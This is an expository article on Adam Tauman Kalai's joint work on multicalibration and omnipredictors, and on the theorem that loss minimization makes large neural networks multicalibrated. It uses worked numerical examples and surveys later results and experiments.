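# Adam Tauman Kalai's work on omnipredictors and multicalibration

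## What are calibration and multicalibration, and how did Kalai come to them?

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning and on AI safety. According to his website, he was an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and at Georgia Tech, worked at Microsoft Research New England from its founding in 2008 until 2023, and is now at OpenAI. He wrote his two main papers on calibration at Microsoft. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai, Omer Reingold, Vatsal Sharan and Udi Wieder, 2021) showed that a single predictor can serve many different purposes if it is calibrated in a strong enough sense. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan, Lunjia Hu, Kalai and Preetum Nakkiran, 2023) connected the same kind of calibration to the ordinary training objective of neural networks. Kalai's papers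 on why language models produce false statements, written with Santosh Vempala and later also Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, began in 2023, before his move to OpenAI, and continued after it. All of this is joint work, apart from a 2004 paper on boosting.

### Predictors, losses and calibration

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and returns an estimated probability f(x) that some event will happen. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A loss function scores a prediction against the outcome, and lower scores are better. Much of machine learning consists of adjusting f until its average loss on the data is small.

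The choice of loss determines whether a predictor does best by reporting the true probability. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.3. Under squared loss, (f(x) − y)², reporting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and every other report gives a higher one; reporting 0, for example, gives 0.3. Under absolute loss, |f(x) − y|, reporting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 0 gives only 0.3. A loss is called proper if its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probability. Squared loss is proper, as is cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers, but absolute loss is not.

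Calibration is a different criterion, classically illustrated by weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated, in the sense of Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage the forecaster uses. In general, a predictor f is calibrated if, for each value v it predicts, the outcome occurs in about a fraction v of the cases with f(x) = v.

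Calibration by itself is a weak property. Dawid noted that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated. If it rains on 30 percent of the days in a year, a daily forecast of 30 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help someone choose between a picnic in July and one in November. Dawid also described a stricter check, which compares the average forecast on a set of days with how often it rained on them. The set can be chosen by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the day before. The constant forecast fails this check if wet days tend to follow wet days, because it then rains on more than 30 percent of the days after a rainy one. Multicalibration uses much the same idea, with groups of people in place of sets of days.

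### Calibration within groups

The original motive for multicalibration was fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Guy Rothblum, 2017; conference version 2018) considers a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. Suppose the members of some community repay less often on average. An algorithm that optimizes the lender's returns may focus on separating good risks from bad ones elsewhere, and give everyone in this community the same low probability of repaying. Those forecasts can be perfectly calibrated on the community as a whole, but the lender still refuses the members who would have repaid.

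Calibration on every possible subset of people would require an essentially perfect predictor, which can't be learned from a small sample of data. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can also always find some subset that did better than forecast, perhaps by luck alone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead fix in advance a collection of groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as checking a combination of four attributes or running a small decision tree, and require calibration within each group. The groups may overlap and need not involve race, sex or other sensitive attributes. If a small decision tree can identify the qualified members of the community, the lender's forecasts for those members have to be accurate.

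Błasiok and colleagues write the condition as a single inequality, a form they credit to Kim and co-authors (2022) and which is slightly more general than the original. A predictor f is multicalibrated if

|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

for every function c in a chosen collection C. E stands for the average over the population. The term y − f(x) is the error on a single case, positive when the event happened and negative when it did not. The auditor function c selects the cases to check: it takes the input x and the forecast f(x), and returns a number between −1 and 1. If c equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, only the group's errors enter the average. Other values give some cases more weight than others, or the opposite sign. The tolerance is γ. Since the formula contains observed outcomes and no unknown true probabilities, anyone with enough labelled data can estimate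 the left-hand side for a given c.

In a population of 1,000 people, everyone receives the forecast 0.3. The outcome occurs for 100 of the 500 people in group A, a rate of 0.2, and for 200 of the 500 in group B, a rate of 0.4. The overall rate is 0.3, which matches the only forecast given, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If c is 1 on group A and 0 on group B, the test gives 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.05, because half the population has forecasts that are 0.1 too high. If c is instead 1 on group B and 0 on group A, the test gives +0.05. At a tolerance of γ = 0.01, the predictor fails on both groups.

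Very small groups get little protection under either definition. One averages the error over the whole population, so a group that makes up 1 percent of it could have forecasts that are wrong by 0.5 and still contribute only 0.005, which passes. The 2018 definition instead bounds the error inside each group, whatever its size, but it exempts a small fraction of the group's members, and its learning guarantees cover only groups above a minimum share of the population.

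A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, restricts the auditor functions to those that depend on x alone. It requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call it "multi-AE", for "accurate in expectation".) Suppose that every member of group A has a true chance of 0.2, but the predictor arbitrarily gives half of them 0 and the other half 0.4. The average forecast in A is still 0.2, so the multiaccuracy test for A gives zero. An auditor function that also depends on the forecast can pick out the members of A who received 0.4. They are a quarter of the population, so the test gives 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.05. Multicalibration therefore rules this predictor out, while multiaccuracy does so only if some group in the collection separates the two halves.

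Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration is limited as an account of fairness, since it addresses discrimination that a learning algorithm adds but not discrimination already in the data. If past lending left few records from a community, there may be too little information to find its qualified members. If wages there are low because of historical injustice, an accurate forecast will pass that injustice on. A rival notion, balance, compares forecasts across groups among people with the same outcome, and earlier work had shown that calibration and balance cannot both hold except in degenerate cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more frequent among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so equalizing error rates would mean understating a real risk to them. That seems right for genetic disease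 but less clearly right for loans, where differences in repayment may themselves result from past discrimination, and they accept that preferential treatment may be appropriate in such cases.

### Repairing a predictor

The 2018 paper also gives a procedure for producing a multicalibrated predictor. It starts with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone and goes through the groups. Within each group, it sorts people into narrow bands by their current forecast, skips the bands with very few people, and compares the average forecast in each remaining band with the outcome's actual rate there. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, the procedure shifts every forecast in that band by the difference, keeping the results between 0 and 1. It repeats this until every band it checks, in every group, is within the tolerance.

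The same corrections work on an existing predictor. For the 1,000 people with a forecast of 0.3, they lower group A's forecast to 0.2 and raise group B's to 0.4, which reduces the average squared loss from 0.21 to 0.20.

When groups overlap, correcting the forecasts for one group can make them wrong for another. Suppose that women make up half of A and half of B, and that the true rates are 0.1 for women in A, 0.3 for men in A, 0.3 for women in B and 0.5 for men in B. After the corrections just described, the forecasts for women average 0.3 against a true rate of 0.2, so the procedure lowers each of them by 0.1. The forecasts in group A then average 0.15, below the true rate of 0.2 that they matched before. They match it again only after the procedure raises the men's forecasts by 0.1.

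This process ends even when the groups overlap, because each correction reduces the squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount. If the tolerance is α and each group holds at least a share s of the population, the number of corrections is at most on the order of 1/(α⁴s), however many groups there are. For multiaccuracy, where the procedure shifts the forecasts for whole groups and ignores the bands, the bound falls to the order of 1/(α²s).

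When learning from a finite sample, a naive version of the procedure could fit noise. The bands change whenever the forecasts change, so the procedure keeps using earlier estimates to choose what to estimate next from the same data. Drawing fresh data for every correction would solve the problem but require many samples. The published procedure instead uses techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single record can influence the estimates, so it needs fewer samples.

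Finding a group that fails is the slow step, because checking groups one at a time takes time proportional to their number, and a rich collection can be enormous. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to search instead with a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds a hypothesis slightly better than guessing whenever the class it searches contains a reasonably good one. They also proved the converse, that any method that achieves multicalibration for a class can serve as a weak agnostic learner for it, so the two tasks are about equally hard. Agnostic learning is notoriously hard for many natural classes, so multicalibration is hard for them too. The notion of weak agnostic learner in these proofs goes back to a 2008 paper on boosting by Kalai, Yishay Mansour and Elad Verbin, so research on multicalibration was using Kalai's work before he wrote about calibration himself.

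### The route from boosting

Boosting combines many weak hypotheses, each only a little better than guessing, into one accurate classifier. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) studied boosting when some of the training labels are wrong at random. They presented a first version in 2003. They modified an algorithm by Mansour and David McAllester, and one of their results depended on changing their assumptions about the weak hypotheses.

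In the usual setting, a weak hypothesis only needs an error rate somewhat below one half. Kalai and Servedio defined a slightly more demanding "okay learner", whose hypotheses must have a covariance with the target that is bounded away from zero. The covariance of a hypothesis c and a label y is E[c·y] − E[c]·E[y]. This requirement matters when the labels are lopsided. If 90 percent of them are 0, a hypothesis that always answers 0 has an error rate of 10 percent, but its covariance with the label is zero because it gives every case the same answer. Given an okay learner, the modified algorithm can reach arbitrarily low error despite the noise.

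Kalai's solo paper, "Learning Monotonic Linear Functions" (2004), also used covariance. According to Gopalan and colleagues, its algorithm splits a portion of the data exactly when some hypothesis in the class has a covariance of at least α with the label. Their own version starts with the whole population in one cell. If a hypothesis covaries with the label inside a cell, the algorithm divides that cell into the cases where the hypothesis equals 1 and those where it equals 0. When there are too many cells, it merges those with similar average labels. It stops when no hypothesis in the class covaries appreciably with the label inside any sizeable cell. It then forecasts each person's label as the average in their cell.

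The earlier example of 1,000 people shows how this relates to calibration. They start in one cell with an average label of 0.3. Suppose the hypothesis c is membership of group A, which half of them belong to. Since 100 of the 1,000 both belong to A and have the outcome, the covariance of c with the label y is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05. The multicalibration test gave the same number because, whenever the forecast f in a cell is the cell's average label, the covariance of c and y within the cell equals the average of c · (y − f). Splitting on membership of A leaves two cells with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4, the same forecasts the repair procedure produced.

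Gopalan and colleagues concluded more generally that when boosting algorithms of this family stop, they have found an approximately multicalibrated partition of the data. The algorithms of 2004 and 2005 were therefore computing such partitions more than a decade before the concept had a name. The link was drawn in retrospect, since the earlier papers aimed to learn generalized linear models and to classify accurately despite noisy labels, not to protect subgroups. The 2021 algorithm also differs from the earlier ones in its details, including what it assumes about the weak learner. Reingold links the two lines of work, having co-written both the multicalibration paper and *Omnipredictors*. The covariance view showed that multicalibration, besides protecting groups, guarantees that within any cell the functions in C can add little to the prediction of who will have the outcome. A multicalibrated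 predictor ought therefore to be useful for more losses than the one used to train it.

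## How can one predictor serve many different loss functions?

Training normally starts with choosing a loss function, but people may not yet know the consequences of different errors. In a medical example from Gopalan and colleagues, an estimate of whether someone has an infectious disease might help decide whether that person can go out for a stroll or work in a nursing home, where a missed case does far more harm. A treatment invented next year will have costs that no one could have accounted for in training. The usual approach requires a separate training run for each of these decisions.

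In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the outcome occurs for 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Suppose that acting on someone who does not have the outcome (a false positive) gives a loss of 1, and failing to act on someone who does (a false negative) gives a loss of 3. For a person with probability p, the average loss is 1 − p from acting and 3p from not acting, so acting is better when p is above 0.25. A decision-maker with a forecast of 0.3 for everyone therefore acts on everyone, and the average loss is 0.7 per person. Acting only on group B would reduce it to 0.6, half from false positives in B and half from false negatives in A.

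The forecasts 0.2 and 0.4 lead to that policy. If the two errors carry the same loss, the threshold moves to 0.5, and the same forecasts lead the decision-maker to act on nobody. The average loss is then 0.3 per person, the lowest possible for a rule based on group membership. The flat forecast does equally well in this case, so its weakness shows only when the two errors carry different losses.

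A model trained for one set of costs cannot always be adjusted afterward to suit another. In another of the paper's examples, x consists of two numbers between 0.1 and 1, and the outcome has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). With equal costs, the best rule is to act when x₁ > x₂, so a linear classifier can use the score x₁ − x₂. With costs of 1 and 3, the best rule is to act when 3x₁ > x₂. The points (0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 1) both have a score of −0.4, so any recalibration of the score gives them the same value. But their probabilities are about 0.17 and 0.375, and under the new costs one should act only on the second.

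### What an omnipredictor guarantees

Let L be a family of loss functions ℓ(y, t), where t is the action taken, and let C be a comparison class of hypotheses, each of which assigns an action c(x) to every input. A predictor f is an (L, C, δ)-omnipredictor if for every loss ℓ in L there is a post-processing function k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ.

The best c may be different for each loss, while f stays the same. The natural choice of k is the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability:

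k*(p) = argmin over t of p·ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, t).

For squared loss, k*(p) is p, and for absolute loss, k* rounds p to 0 or 1. If acting needlessly incurs a loss of 1 and failing to act when needed incurs a loss of 3, k* is the rule "act when p is above 0.25". Computing k* requires the loss function but no data.

The true probabilities would be an omnipredictor for every L and C, with δ = 0, but learning them is impossible in general. One could fit a standard model such as logistic regression and apply k* to its output, but this has no strong guarantee when the true probabilities do not have the form the model assumes. The definition of an omnipredictor makes no assumption about their form and requires only that f do as well as C.

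### Why multicalibration is enough

The proof uses the covariance form of multicalibration. A partition divides the population into cells, and f(x) is the average outcome in x's cell. The partition is α-approximately multicalibrated if, for every c in C, the average over cells, weighted by size, of the absolute covariance of c(x) and y within each cell is at most α. When c takes only the values 0 and 1, this is essentially the original condition, but it also applies when c returns any real number, such as a dose.

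Suppose every loss in L is convex in the action, so the loss at an average of several actions is never more than their average loss. Suppose also that the loss changes by at most M when the action changes by 1 (a Lipschitz condition). Then, by the main theorem, f is an (L, C, 2αM)-omnipredictor.

To see why, fix a loss and a competing hypothesis c, and consider one cell in which the outcome occurs at rate p. The flat forecast, for example, has a single cell with p = 0.3. Let c be the policy of acting on group B alone, whose covariance with the outcome is 0.05. The loss is 3·|1 − t| when y = 1 and |t| when y = 0, so M = 3.

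1. *Convexity reduces the rival to two values.* Replace c(x) by its average among people with y = 1, and by its average among people with y = 0. Convexity ensures that this does not raise the rival's expected loss. No real policy could depend on y in this way, but that only makes the rival harder to beat. In the test case, B contains 200 of the 300 people with the outcome and 300 of the 700 without it. The two values are therefore 2/3 and 3/7, and the loss stays at 0.6.

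2. *Small covariance merges the two values into one.* The covariance of c and y has the same size as P(y = 1) times the gap between the y = 1 average and the overall mean of c. The same holds for y = 0. Replacing both averages by the overall mean therefore adds at most M times the covariance for each value of y, or 2αM in total once one averages over the cells. In the test case both values become 1/2 and the loss rises to 0.8, within the permitted increase of 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3.

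3. *k\* picks the best single value.* The rival now takes the same action for everyone in the cell. Since the outcome occurs there at rate p, and f(x) = p, no constant action does better than k*(f(x)). In the test case that means acting on everyone, which loses 0.7.

If A and B are separate cells, c is constant within each, so the covariances are zero. The theorem then implies that this rival cannot achieve a lower loss, which agrees with the loss of 0.6 above.

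The Lipschitz condition only needs to hold on an interval of actions that contains, for each outcome, an action within ε of the best. The error is then 2αM + ε. This condition covers logistic loss, squared loss and any pair of penalties for false positives and false negatives. It also covers the exponential loss associated with the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, but for that loss M is 1/ε, so α has to be about ε² to keep the total error near ε.

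Computing the predictor requires only a weak agnostic learner for C. Whenever some c in C has covariance at least α with the outcome, the learner must find a function whose covariance is at least some smaller amount w(α). The splitting and merging procedure from boosting then produces a suitable partition with O(1/(α·w(α/2)²)) cells. A learner with a slight advantage in predicting a yes-or-no label is therefore enough to compete with C on every loss in the family.

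Because covariance is linear in c, the guarantee extends to weighted sums of functions in C without further training. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most W, the error is 2αMW + ε. Logistic regression and AdaBoost also search over such sums, each for its own loss. A multicalibrated predictor can do much better than the best sum. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs where every linear combination of the inputs has an expected absolute loss of at least about 1/4, while any sufficiently multicalibrated partition brings the loss close to zero.

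The result also extends to subgroups. If the partition is multicalibrated for every product of a group's membership function and a hypothesis, then f is an omnipredictor within each group, relative to the same hypotheses. A doctor could then use different losses for age groups that react differently to a treatment. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If the hypotheses stay between −1 and 1, the α in the error bound is twenty times as large for a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

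### Where the guarantee fails

Gopalan and colleagues also give a counterexample to a stronger version of the theorem. Let x be three fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let y be 1 when the number of 1s is even. Let C contain every weighted sum of the flips plus a constant. Each flip is independent of y, so every function in C has zero covariance with y, and a single cell with the forecast 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated. Post-processing a constant forecast yields only a constant action, whose expected absolute loss is at least 1/2. However, the rule "answer 1 if at least two flips are 1" is right in six of the eight cases, so its expected loss is 1/4. This rule is a threshold of a function in C, so multicalibration for C does not guarantee an omnipredictor relative to thresholds of C.

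Moving the threshold into the loss shows that the theorem also fails for non-convex losses. Take a loss that depends only on the sign of the action. It is 0 when y = 1 and the action is non-negative, or when y = 0 and the action is negative, and it is 1 otherwise. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 belongs to C and has an expected loss of 1/4, while every constant action has an expected loss of 1/2. The proof fails at its first step, which replaces the function's values with their averages among the cases with y = 1 and among those with y = 0. Both averages are 0, so this step removes the information in the signs. A smooth S-shaped version of the loss causes the same failure with a smaller gap, so the failure does not depend on the loss being discontinuous.

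One could add the thresholds to C before training. The method would then need a weak agnostic learner for the thresholds, which may be much harder to obtain than one for C.

### Later routes to omniprediction

Kalai did not co-write the later papers that addressed these limits, though Gopalan and Reingold co-wrote several. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an approach that does not depend on convexity. It compares real outcomes with simulated ones, which equal 1 with probability f(x). For the simulated outcomes, f is the true probability, so no rival has a lower expected loss than the action k*(f(x)). The same holds approximately for real outcomes if switching from simulated to real outcomes barely changes the expected loss of any rival or of the decision-maker who uses f.

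Calibration is enough to keep the decision-maker's loss stable. For a rival c, the switch changes the expected loss by exactly

E[(ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x))) · (y − f(x))],

so stability is a form of multiaccuracy, with the bracketed difference as the auditor function. Under the flat forecast, and with costs of 1 and 3, the policy of acting on group B alone has a simulated loss of 0.8 and a real loss of 0.6. The forecast is calibrated, but it fails this test.

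Loss outcome indistinguishability, the property that Gopalan, Hu and colleagues test for, requires the difference between the rival's loss and the decision-maker's to be about the same for real and simulated outcomes. For the losses of generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, the bracketed difference is −c(x). Multiaccuracy for C plus overall calibration is then enough, a combination they named calibrated multiaccuracy. If the weak learner guarantees an advantage of σ, achieving calibrated multiaccuracy takes on the order of 1/σ² calls to the learner, compared with 1/(α²σ⁴) for the 2021 algorithm.

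Their method also covers arbitrary bounded losses, convex or not, if f is calibrated and is multiaccurate for all bounded functions of c(x). In the coin-flip example, one of these functions is the threshold rule, which shows that the forecast of 1/2 is inadequate. This again requires a stronger learner, although for yes-or-no hypotheses the enlarged class is hardly more complex than C.

### Is multicalibration necessary?

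These results left open whether an omnipredictor has to be multicalibrated. In *Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (2023), Gopalan, Kim and Reingold proved that a predictor satisfies a stronger notion, swap omniprediction, exactly when it satisfies a slightly strengthened form of multicalibration. In swap omniprediction, an adversary may choose a different loss and a different rival for each value of the forecast. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim note in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) that swap omniprediction for squared loss alone is equivalent to both conditions.

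Ordinary omniprediction requires much less. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) showed that an omnipredictor need not even get the average outcome right. To apply their argument to the coin flips, suppose the forecast stays at 1/2 wherever y is 0 and rises to 1 wherever y is 1. Moving forecasts towards the true probabilities cannot make the resulting decisions worse, so this is still an omnipredictor for convex losses relative to C. Yet the forecasts average 0.75, while y is 1 only half the time. A predictor can therefore do well on many losses without the accuracy within groups that multicalibration was meant to provide. Casacuberta and colleagues also proved that loss outcome indistinguishability, which is more demanding, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy under mild conditions.

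A result on single-index models also suggests that omniprediction is easier to achieve than calibrated multiaccuracy. These models take one weighted sum of the features and pass it through a nondecreasing function. Kalai and Sastry's Isotron algorithm (2009) learns them. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues showed that no algorithm restricted to single-index models can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy in general. But Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues proved in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) that one such model suffices for exact omniprediction over a family of generalized-linear losses, if the population is fully known and the range of actions is bounded.

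### How much data does omniprediction need?

The number of samples the 2022 procedure needed to reach an error of ε grew roughly as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error took about a thousand times as much data. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced this to about d/ε², where d measures the complexity of the class of auditor functions. Halving the error then takes four times as much data, essentially the same as for minimizing a single loss.

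They did it by weakening the calibration requirement. Full calibration checks the average error at each forecast value, while their "proper calibration" in effect checks it above and below each possible cutoff. This is enough because the loss that remains after optimal post-processing is always proper, and proper losses are mixtures of simple losses that each depend on a single cutoff. The result covers all bounded convex losses and many non-convex ones. The algorithm with the best rate is slow because its running time grows with the number of hypotheses. Their faster alternative needs more samples.

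Both algorithms produce randomized predictors, so two people with identical records may receive different forecasts. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness while keeping the 1/ε² rate. Simply fixing the random choices in advance can break calibration. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the outcome never occurs for one and always occurs for the other. A predictor that gives each input 1/3 or 2/3 at random, in the right proportions, is calibrated, but no fixed assignment of those two values is. Noarov and Roth avoid this problem by using the data to narrow the range of allowed forecasts for frequent inputs before fixing the choices. The best possible rate for multicalibration is about 1/ε³, so omniprediction also needs less data.

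Omniprediction is harder when outcomes have more than two classes. The 2021 paper extended its theorem to this case, but its bound on the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gave an algorithm for k classes that needs about 1/ε^(k+1) samples. Methods that achieve omniprediction through calibration and multiaccuracy cannot avoid an exponential dependence on k. Omniprediction itself apparently does not require it, since Bateni and colleagues obtained a rate of 1/ε² for any fixed number of classes, under a condition on the features.

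## Does minimizing a loss make a large neural network multicalibrated?

The algorithms discussed so far achieve multicalibration by looking for groups with systematic errors and correcting those errors. Ordinary training only lowers the average of a single loss. In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues asked whether this alone could produce a multicalibrated predictor, and there were good reasons to think it could not.

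### Why the expected answer was no

Logistic regression can minimize its loss and still be miscalibrated. It passes a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Suppose a single input takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the outcome occurs at rates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The logistic model with the lowest cross-entropy forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, none of which matches the actual rate. Lowering the middle forecast to 0.3 would reduce the loss, but no logistic curve passes through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8.

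A class of predictors may contain one that is multicalibrated and another that has a lower loss but is not. The 2018 repair procedure could make the second predictor multicalibrated and lower its loss further, but the repaired predictor might no longer belong to the class.

Omniprediction made it seem even less likely that minimizing a loss would make a large neural network multicalibrated, because a multicalibrated predictor must perform competitively on every convex Lipschitz loss, and training minimizes only one.

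Minimizing a proper loss does produce multicalibrated predictions if the class of predictors contains the true probabilities, because the minimization leads to those probabilities and they pass every test. Few people would assume that a real network's class contains them, so Błasiok and colleagues looked for a result that did not require this.

### The theorem and its proof

Their main theorem concerns networks of n nodes. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The auditor functions are all those that a network of k nodes can compute from the input x and the forecast f(x). Let OPT(n) be the lowest squared loss that n-node networks can reach on the population. For every k and every α > 0, the following holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n:

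if the squared loss of an n-node network is within ε of OPT(n), the network passes every k-node test to within √(α + ε).

The network's forecasts may be far from the true probabilities, as long as they are close to the best a network of that size can make.

The proof starts from a fact behind the 2018 repair procedure, that a failed test can be used to lower the loss. Suppose the average error, weighted by the auditor function c, is β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]. Expanding the square shows that replacing each forecast f(x) with f(x) + β·c(x, f(x)) lowers the squared loss by 2β² − β²·E[c²], which is at least β² because c stays between −1 and 1. If a new forecast lands below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearer limit brings it closer to the outcome, so the loss cannot rise.

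In the example of 1,000 people who all receive the forecast 0.3, the test for group A gives β = −0.05. The correction lowers the forecast for A to 0.25. Squared loss falls by 0.00375, which is more than the guaranteed 0.0025 because c is zero for half the population.

The corrected predictor is also a neural network, and only a little larger. It uses the n nodes that compute f(x), the k nodes that compute c, and two more that keep the result between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, by contrast, adding a correction to a logistic curve generally doesn't produce another logistic curve.

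Suppose that a network of size n is within ε of OPT(n) but fails some test by more than √(α + ε). The correction lowers its loss by more than α + ε, so OPT(n + k + 2) must be more than α below OPT(n). OPT(n) lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with n, because a larger network can reproduce a smaller one. Therefore at most 1/α such drops can occur along any sequence of sizes spaced k + 2 apart. There are k + 2 of these sequences, one for each starting point, so such a drop can occur at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes n.

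This also removes the conflict with omniprediction. Training minimizes one loss, but on other losses the network only has to do as well as hypotheses simple enough for the auditors to compute, and the auditors can be far smaller than the network.

The number of exceptions can be large. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, up to 100,200 sizes may be unlucky, and at every other size an optimal network passes each test to within 0.1. This tolerance is so loose that the flat forecast of 0.3 would pass the tests for groups A and B, and so would forecasts that are wrong by 0.5 for a fifth of the population. A tolerance of 0.01 requires α = 0.0001, which raises the bound to about 10 million sizes.

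The theorem does not identify the unlucky sizes. Błasiok and colleagues argue that the exact size of a real network is partly arbitrary, so it is unlikely to be an unlucky one. If someone picked n at random from the first 100 million sizes, the chance of an unlucky one would be at most about 0.1 percent for a tolerance of 0.1, and about 10 percent for a tolerance of 0.01.

### Size penalties, cross-entropy and a lower bound

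A penalty on size removes the exceptions. One chooses the network and its size n together, rather than fixing n in advance, to minimize the squared loss plus αn/(k + 2). Adding k + 2 nodes then raises the penalty by α. If the chosen network's total is within ε of the minimum, those extra nodes cannot lower the squared loss by more than α + ε, so the network passes every k-node test to within √(α + ε). It never needs more than (k + 2)/α nodes, because beyond that the penalty alone exceeds 1, the highest possible squared loss. In the example with k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.00001 per node and the network needs at most 100,200 nodes. Błasiok and colleagues compare the penalty to the cost of deploying a larger model.

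The theorem also extends to cross-entropy, although this loss has no upper limit. A constant forecast of 1/2 has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the outcome, so the best loss cannot fall by more than that as networks grow. At most ln 2 · (k + 1)/α sizes are unlucky, and the error at the others is at most √((α + ε)/2). For k = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, at most about 34,700 sizes are unlucky, roughly a third of the bound for squared loss.

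The proof uses little about neural networks beyond the fact that a slightly larger network can incorporate a correction to a smaller one. Decision trees also have this property, and so do juntas, which are functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. A junta's size is the number of inputs it depends on. The same argument shows that, for all but k/α sizes, the best junta of that size is multiaccurate with respect to juntas that depend on k inputs.

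Błasiok and colleagues proved that this bound for juntas is tight up to a constant factor. In their construction, the outcome is the majority result of m fair coin flips. With three flips, recorded as +1 or −1, a predictor that reads only two makes forecasts that are independent of the third. The outcome depends on the third flip, so the test that uses that flip gives 0.25 whatever the forecasts are. In general, when k and m are odd, every predictor that reads at most m − k flips fails some test by more than √(k/m)/π. For small α, a suitable m gives at least k/(6π²α) unlucky sizes, which is within a factor of about 60 of the upper bound. A much better bound for neural networks may exist, but proving it would require using some property of networks that juntas lack.

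### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies to any network near the lowest loss for its size. It does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such a network, and it does not account for the limits of finite data. With enough data, standard generalization bounds would extend the result to networks that minimize the training loss, but Błasiok and colleagues consider those bounds too loose to describe real networks. They think the theorem more closely matches training that goes through the data only once, which they noted was true of most large language models. Each example is then new, so training in effect optimizes the population loss, though one must still assume that it gets close to the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues also offer no guidance on choosing k.

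Kalai and his coauthors warn against concluding that minimizing loss guarantees fairness. Multicalibration cannot protect a group that the inputs do not identify. Race, for example, may be neither recorded nor computable from the other features. Someone with a specific list of groups to protect may need to collect more data, add features or change the architecture. They also say that checking for miscalibrated groups is compatible with rewarding a team for low loss, since the team can lower the loss by correcting any miscalibration it finds.

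### Measurements in trained models

Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic, Nakkiran and Sharan, 2024) was the first broad study of multicalibration in trained models, though the largest model had only 90 million parameters. Nakkiran and Sharan had each written one of the calibration papers with Kalai.

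The study used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. The groups were based on attributes such as age and race, or on words in a comment or review. Hansen and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way and measured the calibration error in the worst group. They tried to reduce this error with two kinds of multicalibration algorithm, one of them the 2018 procedure, in more than 45,000 runs. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates the forecasts without using the groups.

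| Model and data | Worst-group error after ordinary training | After the 2018 procedure | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On most of the tabular data, small neural networks gained little or nothing from multicalibration algorithms. Mortgage data were an exception, where several kinds of model, including neural networks, improved by 0.03 to 0.07. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier with poorly calibrated probabilities, improved a lot, but isotonic regression achieved most of that gain. On text and images, the 2018 procedure reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases. The error fell most for an image model on medical scans, from 0.07 to 0.02.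 For DistilBERT, a small language model, isotonic regression did at least as well, which suggests that much of the error was general miscalibration and not specific to any group.

These results are hard to interpret as a test of the theorem. A couple of dozen hand-picked groups are far fewer than those a k-node network could define, so a model might pass on these groups and fail the theorem's tests. The reverse is also possible, because Hansen and colleagues measured the error inside each group, whereas the theorem's tests average over the whole population and so give small groups little weight.

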